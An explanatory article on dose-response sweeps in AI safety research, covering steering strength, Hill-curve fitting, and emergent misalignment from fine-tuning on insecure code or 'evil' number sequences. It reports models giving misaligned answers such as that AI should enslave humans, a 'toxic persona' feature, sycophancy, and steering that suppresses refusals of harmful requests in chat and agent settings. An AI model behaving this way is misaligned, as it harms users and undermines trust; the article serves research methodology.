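# Dose-response sweeps and graded ablations in AI safety experiments

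## Doses, lesions and the quantities varied in a language model

A dose-response sweep applies one intervention at several strengths and records what happens at each. Pharmacologists have long used such sweeps to measure how a drug's effect changes with the amount given. Researchers in AI safety, who study how AI systems come to behave harmfully and how to prevent it, now run them on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The dose is the amount of the intervention, such as how strongly the experimenter alters the model's internal workings or how much of its training data is bad. The response is the behaviour measured at each dose, usually how often the model does something. A graded ablation is the same kind of experiment, in which the experimenter removes or impairs part of the model in steps instead of all at once. Many experiments in the field are simpler single-setting demonstrations,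 which compare no intervention with one strength of it.

A sweep in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows that the difference matters in practice. The experimenters added a multiple of one internal direction to the state of Google's Gemma model while it answered questions such as which subject it genuinely enjoys thinking about. Without the intervention, Gemma nearly always opened with a disclaimer such as "As a large language model". The experimenters collected 36 answers at each of seven doses.

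| Multiple added | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers in a "we" voice | Answers flagged as broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

Someone who compared only 0 with +200 would find the same rate of disclaimers and might conclude that the direction has nothing to do with them, although the rate had almost no room to rise. Comparing 0 with −200 would show a fall to 61.1%, in text that still made sense, with every answer now written as "we". Comparing 0 with +400 would show about the same fall, differing from the −200 result by only two answers out of 36, but this time because the text had become strongly repetitive. This happened at both extremes, and the automatic check for broken text missed most of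 it.

### The curve in pharmacology

A plot of the response against the dose, with a dose of zero included, is a dose-response curve. The formula that people most often fit to one comes from the British physiologist A. V. Hill. Gesztelyi, Zsuga and colleagues, in *The Hill equation and the origin of quantitative pharmacology*, date its publication to 22 January 1910. Hill wanted to describe how haemoglobin takes up oxygen, and pharmacologists later borrowed the equation for drug effects of all sorts. In the form most useful here it reads:

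E = E0 + (Emax − E0) × x^n / (x^n + EC50^n)

Here x is the dose and E is the response at that dose. E0 is the baseline, the response at a dose of zero. Emax is the level that the response approaches as the dose grows without limit. EC50, the midpoint, is the dose that gives half of the largest effect above baseline. The Hill coefficient, n, sets how steeply the curve climbs. The equation in *Hill Coefficient and the “Concentration-Effect” Relationship* (Noël, 2020) has no E0, which suits a drug whose effect starts at zero. Language models often show a little of the behaviour being studied before any intervention, so the equation used for them needs a baseline term.

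With E0 = 0, Emax = 0.8, EC50 = 4 and n = 2, the formula gives 0.8 × 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.16 at dose 2. At dose 4 it gives 0.8 × 16 / (16 + 16) = 0.40, which is half the maximum because the dose equals EC50. At dose 8 it gives 0.8 × 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.64. If the response is the share of answers in which a model lies, the model lies in 16%, 40% and 64% of its answers at these doses. Doubling the dose from 2 to 4 adds 24 percentage points, as does doubling it from 4 to 8. Doubling it again to 16 adds only about 11, because the response is approaching its maximum of 80%.

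The coefficient n determines how wide a range of doses an experimenter has to cover. In the ordinary case, n = 1, Noël's rule of thumb is that the dose must rise about a hundredfold to take the effect from 10% to 90% of its maximum (the formula gives 81-fold). With n = 2, a ninefold rise is enough, from about 1.3 to 12 in the worked example. Two doses chosen without knowing where such a steep curve rises could easily both fall on its flat parts.

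Pharmacologists differ a little on whether n in the Hill equation reveals anything about the underlying mechanism. Noël warns that Hill meant the equation to describe data, and that reading n as a count of binding sites is a mistake. Aronson (2019), in *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*, is more willing to infer mechanism, and takes a slope of one to imply that one drug molecule acts on one target molecule. Both can draw on a physical theory of how drugs act. *A binding question* credits the pharmacologist A. J. Clark with the proposal that a drug's effect is proportional to the number of cell receptors it occupies. A language model has no such receptors, so a good fit to the Hill equation there summarises the measurements but doesn't identify the mechanism.

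### Potency and efficacy

A drug's potency is how little of it is needed to produce an effect, and its efficacy is the largest effect it can produce at any dose. The position of a dose-response curve along the dose axis shows potency, and the height of its plateau shows efficacy. Aronson illustrates both with R. P. Stephenson's measurements of how pieces of guinea-pig gut contracted when exposed to a series of related salts. The ethyl, butyl and hexyl salts all produced the same maximum contraction, but butyl needed the lowest concentrations and ethyl the highest. The heptyl, octyl and nonyl salts did not reach that maximum at any concentration. A highly potent drug therefore does not necessarily have a strong effect, though *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* criticises laboratories for often optimising drugs as if it did.

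Testing a single dose cannot separate the effects of the ceiling and the midpoint. Suppose a second intervention has a lower ceiling (Emax = 0.5) and a lower midpoint (EC50 = 2) than the one in the worked example, with n still 2. At dose 4 it gives 0.5 × 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.40, the same response as the first, so an experimenter who tested only that dose would call them equal. At dose 2 the second intervention looks stronger (0.25 against 0.16), and at dose 8 it looks weaker (0.47 against 0.64).

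*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows in real models that comparing effects at a single dose can mislead. The experiment applied the same internal push to a model in ordinary chat and to the same model working as an agent, calling tools and reading the results in a loop. Such comparisons are commonly summarized by dividing the effect on the agent by the effect in chat. For one push on Qwen2.5-7B, this ratio was 10.05 at one dose and 0.835 at another, so the agent setting seemed to amplify the push tenfold or dampen it slightly, depending on the dose. The midpoint of the fitted curve had moved from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent, a change in potency. Pinto is more cautious about efficacy. The fitted plateaus agreed closely between the two settings, but when a push suppresses refusals, the curve bottoms out near zero refusals in both settings, however many there were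 to remove. Pinto fits a curve only when each setting has at least five doses, spread over at least a fourfold range that contains the midpoint.

### Thresholds, ceilings and the useful range

A threshold is a dose below which no effect is seen with the measure in use. With Stephenson's ethyl salt, the gut did not contract at a concentration of about one millionth of a mole per litre. An observed threshold can depend on how sensitive the measure is. Under the Hill formula, every dose above zero gives some response, so there is no true threshold. In the worked example, a dose of 0.4 gives a rate of 0.8%, and an experimenter who sampled 100 answers at that dose would see no cases nearly half the time. Similarly, a response may level off at a ceiling because the intervention has reached its full efficacy, or only because a rate cannot go above 100%.

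All the curves so far are monotonic, meaning the response only rises or only falls as the dose grows. Some responses are non-monotonic, such as that to Stephenson's decyl salt, which produced increasing contraction up to a certain dose and less above it.

A drug also does harm, usually at higher doses than it needs to start helping. The therapeutic window is the range of doses in between, where the benefit is large and the side effects are still acceptable. *Controlled Drug Delivery Systems* measures this margin by dividing the dose that is toxic to half of the subjects by the dose that works in half of them.

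Interventions on language models can also have a narrow window of useful strengths. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, pushed a Qwen model along a direction linked with deference and counted the tool calls it made on its own initiative. These rose by 0.23 standard deviations at strength 1 and by 0.80 at strength 2. At strength 3 the model made no tool call of any kind in 84% of the test scenarios, against 38% with no push, which Yap takes as a sign that the output had broken down. Of the three strengths, only strength 2 fell within the window. Yap also tested a direction linked with eagerness to use tools. At strength 2 the model went without a tool call in more scenarios than it did with no push, but at strength 3 it made about three times its usual number of calls. A test at strength 2 alone would have wrongly suggested that this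 direction reduces tool use.

### Lesion studies

Graded ablation comes more from neurology than from pharmacology. In a lesion study, researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what a patient or an animal can no longer do after damage to it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the case of the patient H.M., who lost most of the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from the medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. From this, researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. Such an inference is stronger when the damage spares other abilities. *Methods matter* explains that it is stronger still when damage somewhere else produces the reverse pattern.

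The size of a lesion complicates inferences about which region causes a symptom. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, point out that a large lesion usually contains a small critical part, which causes the symptom, surrounded by much incidental damage. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so the same neighbouring regions tend to be damaged together, and the incidental damage then correlates with the symptom across patients without causing it. A small lesion can hide a region's role. If a different set of regions can sustain the same ability, the patient may show no deficit, and the damaged region will look irrelevant even though it normally supported that ability. These problems are a reason to vary how much one removes, as the psychologist Karl Lashley did with rats.

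Artificial networks remove some of these difficulties, because an experimenter can delete exactly the chosen part, put it back and start again. This deliberate removal is called ablation. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies lesion reasoning to an artificial network.

### What experimenters vary in a language model

A language model has a very large number of parameters, which are numerical values set during training. When the model processes a prompt, it uses them to compute further values, called activations, layer by layer. Activations last only while the model is processing that text. Some interventions act on the activations while the model runs, and others change the parameters beforehand.

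#### Steering strength

Steering acts on the activations. The experimenter collects the model's activations on texts that express some concept, then on texts that do not, averages each group and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference, v, is the steering vector. If h stands for the activations at some layer, steering replaces them with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. In a toy model with only two activations, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that v = (2, 0). Steering the state (0, 5) at strength 2 then gives (4, 5). Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Unlike the dose of a drug, α can be negative, which pushes the model away from the concept. It also depends on the length of v, since a vector twice as long needs only half the strength for the same push.

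Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used a simplified model to predict the effect of increasing α, then tested the predictions on eleven real language models. The rate at which answers expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve much like Hill's. General performance, measured by how well the model predicts ordinary text, got worse on both sides of zero. When α is small, this damage grows with its square, so doubling α roughly quadruples the damage. There is therefore a middle range of α where answers express the concept clearly and the damage is still tolerable.

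A large enough steering vector will disturb a model whatever its direction, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared persona vectors with random ones in a sweep on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In Gemma, vectors for critical personas reduced sycophancy, and by a coefficient of 1,000 their results fell outside the range of the random vectors' results. The gap was widest at 2,000. In Qwen, some conditions had already degraded at 500. The random vectors' own effects also changed with the coefficient, so a control run at one strength can't be used for another.

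A model has degraded if its output is no longer coherent, meaning sensible text that addresses the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added the vector for a concept such as "dust" to the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at varying strengths and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes and identified the concept before otherwise mentioning it. At low strengths the model typically reported nothing. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best, with success on about 20% of trials at the best layer. At high strengths the answers strayed from the question and eventually became garbled. Mentions of the concept in answers to unrelated questions kept increasing with strength, so counting every mention would have produced a different curve.

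#### Bad training data

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The dose can be the number of bad examples in that set or their share of it. The same number is a smaller share of a larger set, so 600 bad examples make up 10% of a set of 6,000 but 1% of a set of 60,000.

Much of the interest in this dose comes from emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no comment about it. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original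 GPT-4o gave none. Models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not behave like this. They are a better zero dose for a sweep than the original GPT-4o, because they hold the amount of training fixed and change only its quality.

Training time can also serve as the dose. Betley and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, after every ten steps of fine-tuning. On their finer-grained measures of misalignment, the versions trained on insecure and secure code began to diverge after about 40 steps.

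#### Removal, noise and size

An experimenter can remove a component gradually by multiplying its output by a number that goes from 1 (intact) down to 0 (removed). Alternatively, the experimenter can remove some components completely and leave the rest intact, in which case the dose is the number removed. "Half removed" means that every component runs at half strength under the first method, and that half of the components are missing under the second.

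Experimenters can also damage a model less selectively by adding random noise to its parameters or activations. The dose is the typical size of the random numbers added. The noise doesn't target a particular behaviour, so any change in behaviour must reflect how much disturbance the model can absorb.

Model size, normally measured by the number of parameters, differs from the other quantities because researchers can't vary it in a given model while keeping everything else fixed. A sweep over sizes compares separate models, which may also differ in their training. The parameter count can be ambiguous too, since the Qwen model that Yap steered has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Betley and colleagues saw emergent misalignment rise to about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1 and nearly vanish in weaker models. The choice of model therefore looks like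 a second dose, although capability and size are different quantities.

### Three views of the sweep

On one view, a single well-chosen setting can be enough, because one clear case shows that a behaviour can occur. On another, the whole curve is the evidence, partly because a response that grows with exposure supports a causal link, as epidemiologists argue. The most sceptical view is that intervention strength is not really a dose, since the same α can mean different things in different models and a stronger intervention may have a different kind of effect, not just a larger one.

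## What one well-chosen setting can establish

A single setting is enough to show that something can happen. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist. Failing to see one in a particular place, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, does not establish that there are none somewhere else. Similarly, finding no effect at one dose in a sweep does not rule out an effect at another. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial laboratory experiments on related grounds in 1983, arguing that their findings can be interesting because they show what can occur, even if it rarely does.

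### Emergent misalignment as an existence proof

The first emergent misalignment experiment, from February 2025, made a claim of this kind. Betley and colleagues used a training set made up entirely of insecure code, the largest possible share of bad data, and the misaligned answers that followed showed that such narrow training can cause broad misalignment. The result surprised researchers in the field. The extreme dose was a sensible choice because a weaker one might have produced no effect and left the question open.

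Good controls were more useful here than extra doses would have been. Betley and colleagues trained some models on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for security holes, for example for teaching. They trained others to comply with harmful requests. Neither group became misaligned in the way the original models did. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the insecure answers as well as their content. A sweep over the share of insecure code could not have tested this, because every dose would have contained the same kind of example.

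Later experiments extended the claim to new settings. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model that they had told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. Misalignment appeared again, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Other researchers found it after training on bad medical advice, and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. These results show that the effect is not limited to insecure code or to GPT-4o, but they don't show how much bad data is needed to produce it.

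Answering that takes a lot of compute, because each share of bad data requires training a new model. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with five random seeds to see how much their results varied by chance. With five seeds each, two datasets require ten models, and a sweep over seven shares would need 35. Steering takes less compute because the same model can run at any strength, but each strength still needs its own set of answers. The sweeps in Pinto's comparison of chat and agents took 137,600 model runs.

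### Calibrating a strength in advance

An experimenter who can run the main test at only one strength can still choose that strength by a rule. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), when they looked for the internal features behind the effect. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to find such directions, and the one for GPT-4o had 2.1 million of them. They kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data.

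They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at a strength of 0.4, measured relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer. In their experience, this strength usually changed the behaviour in an interesting way while keeping the text coherent. Next, they tested the 40 features that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths each, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature they kept the highest strength at which incoherence was at most 10%, and compared the features at those strengths. This procedure needed about 1,600 combinations of feature and strength, compared with 15,000 for a sweep of all 1,000 features.

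Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

The incoherence limit makes the comparison between features fairer than a common strength would. Suppose that one feature garbles the text at a strength of 0.3 and another only at 0.7. At 0.4, the first would produce mostly nonsense, while the second might have barely begun to act. With the limit, the experimenter applies each feature as strongly as the limit allows. If the effect is still growing at that point, the experimenter is comparing something close to efficacy, which here means the largest effect a feature can have before too much of the text breaks down. Potency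 doesn't affect the comparison, because each feature has its own strength.

The initial screen at 0.4 would miss a feature that starts to act only at 0.6, so that feature would never reach the 15-strength sweep. The procedure is therefore good evidence that the ten chosen features can control misalignment, but much weaker evidence that the other 990 can't.

The same kind of limit can determine how long to train a model. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad answers. Misalignment increased during training, but so did incoherence. They therefore tested the latest version with less than 5% incoherence, and less than 15% on a looser definition.

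Other calibration rules choose the strength with the largest effect, which need not be the largest strength. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search over whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, followed by a finer search in steps of 0.1 around the best one. The chosen strength is the one that produces the most of the desired trait among those with an average coherence score of at least 75. The first search uses only five questions per combination of layer and strength, so chance can affect which strength is chosen.

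Picking the best result also inflates it if the experimenter reports the same answers that guided the choice. *Playing Devil's Advocate* avoided most of this problem by splitting its questions in half. It used one half to choose the coefficient at which each persona vector differed most, in the expected direction, from the average of ten random vectors, then kept that coefficient fixed for the test on the other half. The separation was not perfect because the split was repeated with different random seeds, but 85% to 88% of the test questions had played no part in the tuning.

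### What a single reading leaves open

A single setting gives only one point on the curve, however carefully it is chosen. It is weakest as evidence that an intervention has no effect. Even at the tested dose, 100 answers without a misaligned one are compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Collecting more answers narrows this uncertainty but doesn't show what happens at higher doses. The choice of questions also matters. Some of the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code showed no emergent misalignment on the original questions but showed it when they had to answer in a Python template.

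A fixed strength can also determine which of two effects looks larger. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) reports on steering meant to improve a model's accuracy in various languages. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average gain peaked at a strength of about 0.2 and then shrank. On PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the average gain was still growing at 1.0, the highest strength in the sweep. Comparing the tasks at 0.2 would favour XNLI, because its gain peaks there while the gain on PAWS-X is still at an early stage, whereas comparing them at 1.0 would favour PAWS-X.

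A single dose can show which of two methods is better if the ranking is the same at every dose, but the size of the lead may still vary. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary steering with a corrected version that tries to change some of a model's values without disturbing others. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the corrected version scored higher at all five strengths, but its lead was 7.3 percentage points at strength 15 and 21.0 at strength 45. The experimenters could only learn that the ranking was stable by testing more than one strength.

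A worked example shows why the size of an effect is so hard to read from one dose. Suppose that a steering vector makes a model lie, that the model never lies without it, and that the response follows the Hill formula with Emax = 0.8 and n = 2. The midpoint is 8 in chat. When the same model works as an agent, the midpoint is 4 and everything else stays the same. The effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat is then

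[0.8x² / (x² + 16)] ÷ [0.8x² / (x² + 64)] = (x² + 64) / (x² + 16)

The table compares this agent with another one, whose midpoint is still 8 but whose ceiling is about 0.94 instead of 0.8.

| Dose | Chat | Agent with lower midpoint | Ratio to chat | Agent with higher ceiling | Ratio to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 16.0% | 3.4 | 5.5% | 1.18 |
| 4 | 16.0% | 40.0% | 2.5 | 18.8% | 1.18 |
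| 8 | 40.0% | 64.0% | 1.6 | 47.1% | 1.18 |
| 16 | 64.0% | 75.3% | 1.18 | 75.3% | 1.18 |

For the agent with the lower midpoint, the ratio falls from 3.4 to 1.18 as the dose rises, although only potency has changed. One experimenter could correctly report "3.4 times the effect" for this agent and another "18% more". The two agents give the same reading at dose 16, but at dose 2 the agent with the lower midpoint lies almost three times as often as the other.

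Some researchers summarise the responses at several doses with a slope. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) defines steerability as the slope of a straight line through the average responses at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5. This uses more information than a single reading, but it doesn't separate potency from efficacy, because a higher ceiling makes the slope steeper and a lower midpoint can too. If the response is a straight line throughout the range, shifting the whole curve sideways doesn't change the slope.

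### The same push in chat and in an agent

Pinto's research on agents began with ratios like those in the table. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026), a July preprint, reported that steering Qwen2.5-7B against refusing harmful requests had 1.45 times as much effect in an agent as in chat. A comparison across models, mostly averaging over a few neighbouring doses, gave ratios from 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B. Agent work seemed to amplify steering in Gemma and weaken it in Yi.

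Pinto later replaced that preprint with *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, which is based on full sweeps of eight combinations of model and push, over six models. Some of the pushes make a model refuse harmless requests, and others stop it refusing harmful ones. Each model received the same 200 requests in plain chat and inside an agent scaffold, the surrounding text that sets it to work as an agent. The task wording was identical, but only the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging the model to comply, so the scaffold was not the only difference.

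In all five combinations where Pinto could score the ratio for this purpose, it was above 1 at one dose and below 1 at another, so whether a model counted as an amplifier or an attenuator depended on the dose. A change in the midpoint alone could not have caused this, because in the worked example a lower midpoint gives a ratio that approaches 1 but never falls below it. Pinto also tested whether the agent's curve was the chat curve shifted along the dose axis, and rejected that. The curves must therefore differ between the two settings in something other than their midpoints.

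The direction of the midpoint shift differed between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the midpoint was 12.4 units lower in the agent when the push induced refusals and 10.9 units lower when it suppressed them. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 5.5 units lower when the push suppressed refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint for inducing refusals was higher in the agent (confidence interval 0.8 to 1.3). Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear shift.

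Llama's result also shows that testing a single dose can make an intervention look almost ineffective. In the original preprint, Pinto tested the refusal-inducing push on Llama at a coefficient of 4, where its effect in the agent was only about 6% of its effect in chat. The higher midpoint suggests that the push does work in the agent but needs a somewhat larger dose.

The evidence for upward shifts is thin, though, because Llama is the only clear case. Pinto's main analysis includes high doses at which the push no longer separates chat from agent better than random vectors do. Without those doses, Llama's estimated shift stays positive, but its confidence interval includes zero. Pinto also leaves two of the eight combinations out of the general conclusions, including an OLMo case in which the text had broken down.

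Part of the shift could come from the agent scaffold, which gives the experimenter more places to add the vector, so the same coefficient can amount to more steering in total. When Pinto matched the places in the two settings, the midpoint still moved in the same direction. The additional places did strengthen the steering, but they explained less than half of the shift.

#### How many doses a midpoint needs

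Pinto's rule required five doses over a fourfold range. The original preprint had 25 combinations of model, push and layer with several doses in both chat and agent, but only one met the rule, so refitting the old data was not an option.

A sweep needs enough doses, and some of them must fall where the response changes. When Pinto pushed Llama against refusing in chat, it refused 72% of requests at dose 4 and none at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32. The agent gave the same results at the doses tested there. The entire drop happened between doses 4 and 8, where Pinto took no measurements. The agent sweep was one dose short of the required five, but adding a dose of 24 would have met the requirement without helping to locate the midpoint. For the new sweeps, Pinto first ran a small pilot in chat to find where the response changes, then placed the doses around that region.

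Even with enough doses, the estimate depends on the formula for the curve. Pinto used a four-parameter S-shaped curve, similar to Hill's. Trying other formulas changed the estimated size of a midpoint shift by up to a factor of three, and the original formula fit best by a standard measure in only one of five combinations. Pinto therefore relies on the direction of the shifts, not their exact size. A fitted midpoint is more informative than a single ratio, but it requires assuming a formula for the curve, which the ratio doesn't.

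#### Predictions that failed

An automated AI research system ran the experiments under Pinto's direction and recorded most of the predictions before the data existed. Several were wrong. In the original preprint, Pinto predicted that steering would be amplified in models that already refuse less as agents than in chat. Yi refused less as an agent, by 52 percentage points, but steering had less effect on it in that role than in chat.

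The replacement was meant to forecast the midpoint shift from measurements that don't require the model to generate text. On the four models used to develop it, its forecasts had an average error of 0.28 units, against 2.96 for the best existing measure. Pinto then recorded a forecast for a new model before running the sweep, and the forecast failed both criteria set in advance. The low average error on only four models had been weak evidence that the method would work on a fifth.

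In two of the failed predictions, Pinto underestimated how informative the ratio would be. Pinto expected that some combinations would yield no usable ratio at any dose, but every combination yielded at least one. Pinto also expected the ratio to be compatible with no change in potency in all three combinations where this could be tested. This held in two, but in the third the ratio alone was enough to rule out an unchanged midpoint.

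#### When the ratio is the right number

Pinto does not regard the original ratios as wrong, because a ratio is well defined once the dose is stated, and the preprint stated it. For a developer who plans to steer an agent at exactly that strength and in that same scaffold, the ratio may be the most useful number to have, and fitting a midpoint would be unnecessary. The problem arises when someone omits the dose and describes the model itself as an amplifier.

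To show what can go wrong in that case, Pinto looked for similar ratios that came from opposite changes in potency. Each of the 80 pairs of readings combined one where the midpoint rose with one where it fell. The confidence intervals for the ratio overlapped in nine pairs, and in five of those both intervals were narrow. All nine depend on Llama, the only model whose midpoint clearly rose, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Pinto claims only that it can happen, which one good pair is enough to show.

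## A graded response as evidence of cause

To show that an intervention caused an effect, an experimenter has to rule out other explanations. Researchers who treat the whole dose-response curve as the evidence argue that a response that grows with the dose rules out more of these than a difference in response between two doses.

Chance is one of those alternatives. If an intervention does nothing and the measurements contain only noise, the response at a single dose will exceed the baseline half the time. With three doses and a baseline, the response will rise at every step only one time in 24, and with six doses, one time in 5,040. Collecting more answers at two doses would guard against chance just as well, so the better reason to measure the curve is that it can also count against explanations other than chance.

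### Bradford Hill's biological gradient

The classic version of this argument comes from the English medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (not the A. V. Hill of the Hill equation). In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture from January 1965, he listed nine features of an association to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. The fifth was a "biological gradient", meaning a dose-response curve.

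The main example was smoking. The annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among doctors who did not smoke, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. If some other habit of smokers were the real cause, it would have to become more common or more intense as smoking increased, and Bradford Hill argued that anything so closely linked to the amount of smoking should be easy to detect. If light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, a causal explanation would have had to be more complicated, which would have weakened the case but not necessarily defeated it.

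Bradford Hill held that none of his nine features, including a graded response, could prove causation, and that none was indispensable. Researchers often struggle to measure an exposure, such as dust in a factory, well enough to draw a dose-response curve. The strongest support might come from an experiment, such as reducing the dust and seeing whether fewer workers fall ill.

### Confounders and thresholds

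A gradient can appear without a causal link. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of Down syndrome, which becomes more common with birth rank, from first children to second children and so on. Mothers tend to be older when they have later children, and their age raises the risk, while birth rank itself does not. The mother's age is a confounder, a third factor that is linked to the supposed cause and affects the outcome. Because it rises with birth rank, it produces a gradient between birth rank and the syndrome.

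Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, conclude that confounding produces gradients so easily that they may be worth less as evidence than many researchers think. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, still raises the rating of a non-randomised study by one level if the study shows a gradient. Randomised trials normally start two levels higher, so a gradient closes only half the gap.

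A real cause can also act without a gradient. Rothman and Greenland give the example of DES, a hormone drug that caused a vaginal cancer in some daughters of women who were prescribed it while pregnant. The risk jumped once and did not keep rising with the dose, possibly because every dose in use was large enough to have the full effect. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* adds the example of inhaled steroids for asthma, which presumably improve lung function although researchers have found no dose-response relationship. It also describes a less demanding standard, which requires only that the curve match the shape a theory predicts.

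Such predictions proved useful in a debate about oestrogen. Women who took replacement oestrogen had a much higher rate of cancer of the womb lining. Critics suggested that oestrogen was only causing bleeding, which led women to see doctors, who then found existing cancers early. If so, the risk should have been highest among women who had just started taking it, whereas if oestrogen caused the cancer, the risk should have grown with use. Among recent users, the association was the same for short-term and long-term use. This result did not show the rise that a causal effect predicted, but it ruled out the early peak that the critics' explanation required. Rothman and Greenland regard it as refuting that explanation for all but a small fraction of cases.

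Experiments on language models avoid the usual kind of confounding, because the experimenter sets the dose and can apply every dose to the same prompts. However, general disturbance to the model also increases with the dose, much as the mother's age increases with birth rank, and this disturbance can produce a graded response by itself.

### How drug trials choose their doses

Drug developers have had to work out which doses reveal a curve. Their main guideline is ICH E4, which the FDA published as *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994). It notes that companies often used to market drugs at doses well onto the plateau of the curve. High doses of thiazide diuretics, for instance, lowered patients' potassium without lowering their blood pressure any further.

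The guideline recommends as wide a range of doses as is practical and safe. If the doses are all too high or too close together, they will seem equally effective, and even the lowest may be more than patients need. The same can happen with a language model. In the first worked example, where the ceiling is 80% and the midpoint is 4, doses of 32, 64 and 128 make the model lie in 78.8%, 79.7% and 79.9% of its answers. Without a dose of zero, an experimenter might conclude that the intervention does nothing. Adding a zero dose reveals the effect but not the midpoint, which could lie anywhere below 32. Locating it takes doses on both sides, such as 2 and 8, which is why Pinto's rule required a range that contains the midpoint.

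The way doses are assigned can also distort the results. In some trials, doctors raise each patient's dose until the patient responds. The patients who respond least then get the highest doses, so the drug seems to work less well at high doses than at medium ones. Patients may also recover by themselves as the dose rises, which makes the higher doses look better than they are. In its guideline, the FDA therefore generally prefers trials designed to compare several doses. Giving separate groups fixed doses also helps researchers avoid missing an effective dose when higher doses work less well.

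The first of these problems arises if an experimenter raises the steering strength separately for each prompt until the model complies. Experimenters can easily avoid it by running every prompt at every dose, each time in a fresh context. This works less well in a longer conversation, because the model's replies under one dose stay in the text when the dose changes.

### What a trend test, a slope and a curve assume

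The simplest way to analyze the responses is to treat the doses as labels and compare each group with the zero-dose group. This requires few assumptions about the curve but gives no information about doses between those tested. A trend test uses the pattern across all doses. It multiplies the response at each dose by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with the noise. The weights add up to zero, so a flat response gives a total of zero.

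The weights affect what the test can detect. The table shows three sets of weights for doses 0, 1, 2 and 3, each suited to a different shape. Dividing each total by the square root of the sum of the squared weights makes the scores comparable. For the steady rise in the first row, the matching weights give (−10 + 20 + 90) / √20 = 22.4.

| Responses at doses 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Steady rise (−3, −1, 1, 3) | Early plateau (−3, 1, 1, 1) | Late rise (−1, −1, −1, 3) |
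|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 22.4 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 0%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 20.1 | 26.0 | 8.7 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 30% | 20.1 | 8.7 | 26.0 |
| 0%, 30%, 30%, 0% | 0 | 17.3 | −17.3 |

The weights for a steady rise work fairly well for all three rising shapes but completely miss a response that rises and then falls. Using the early-plateau weights on a late rise cuts the score to a third, so the experimenter would need about nine times as many answers to detect the rise as reliably.

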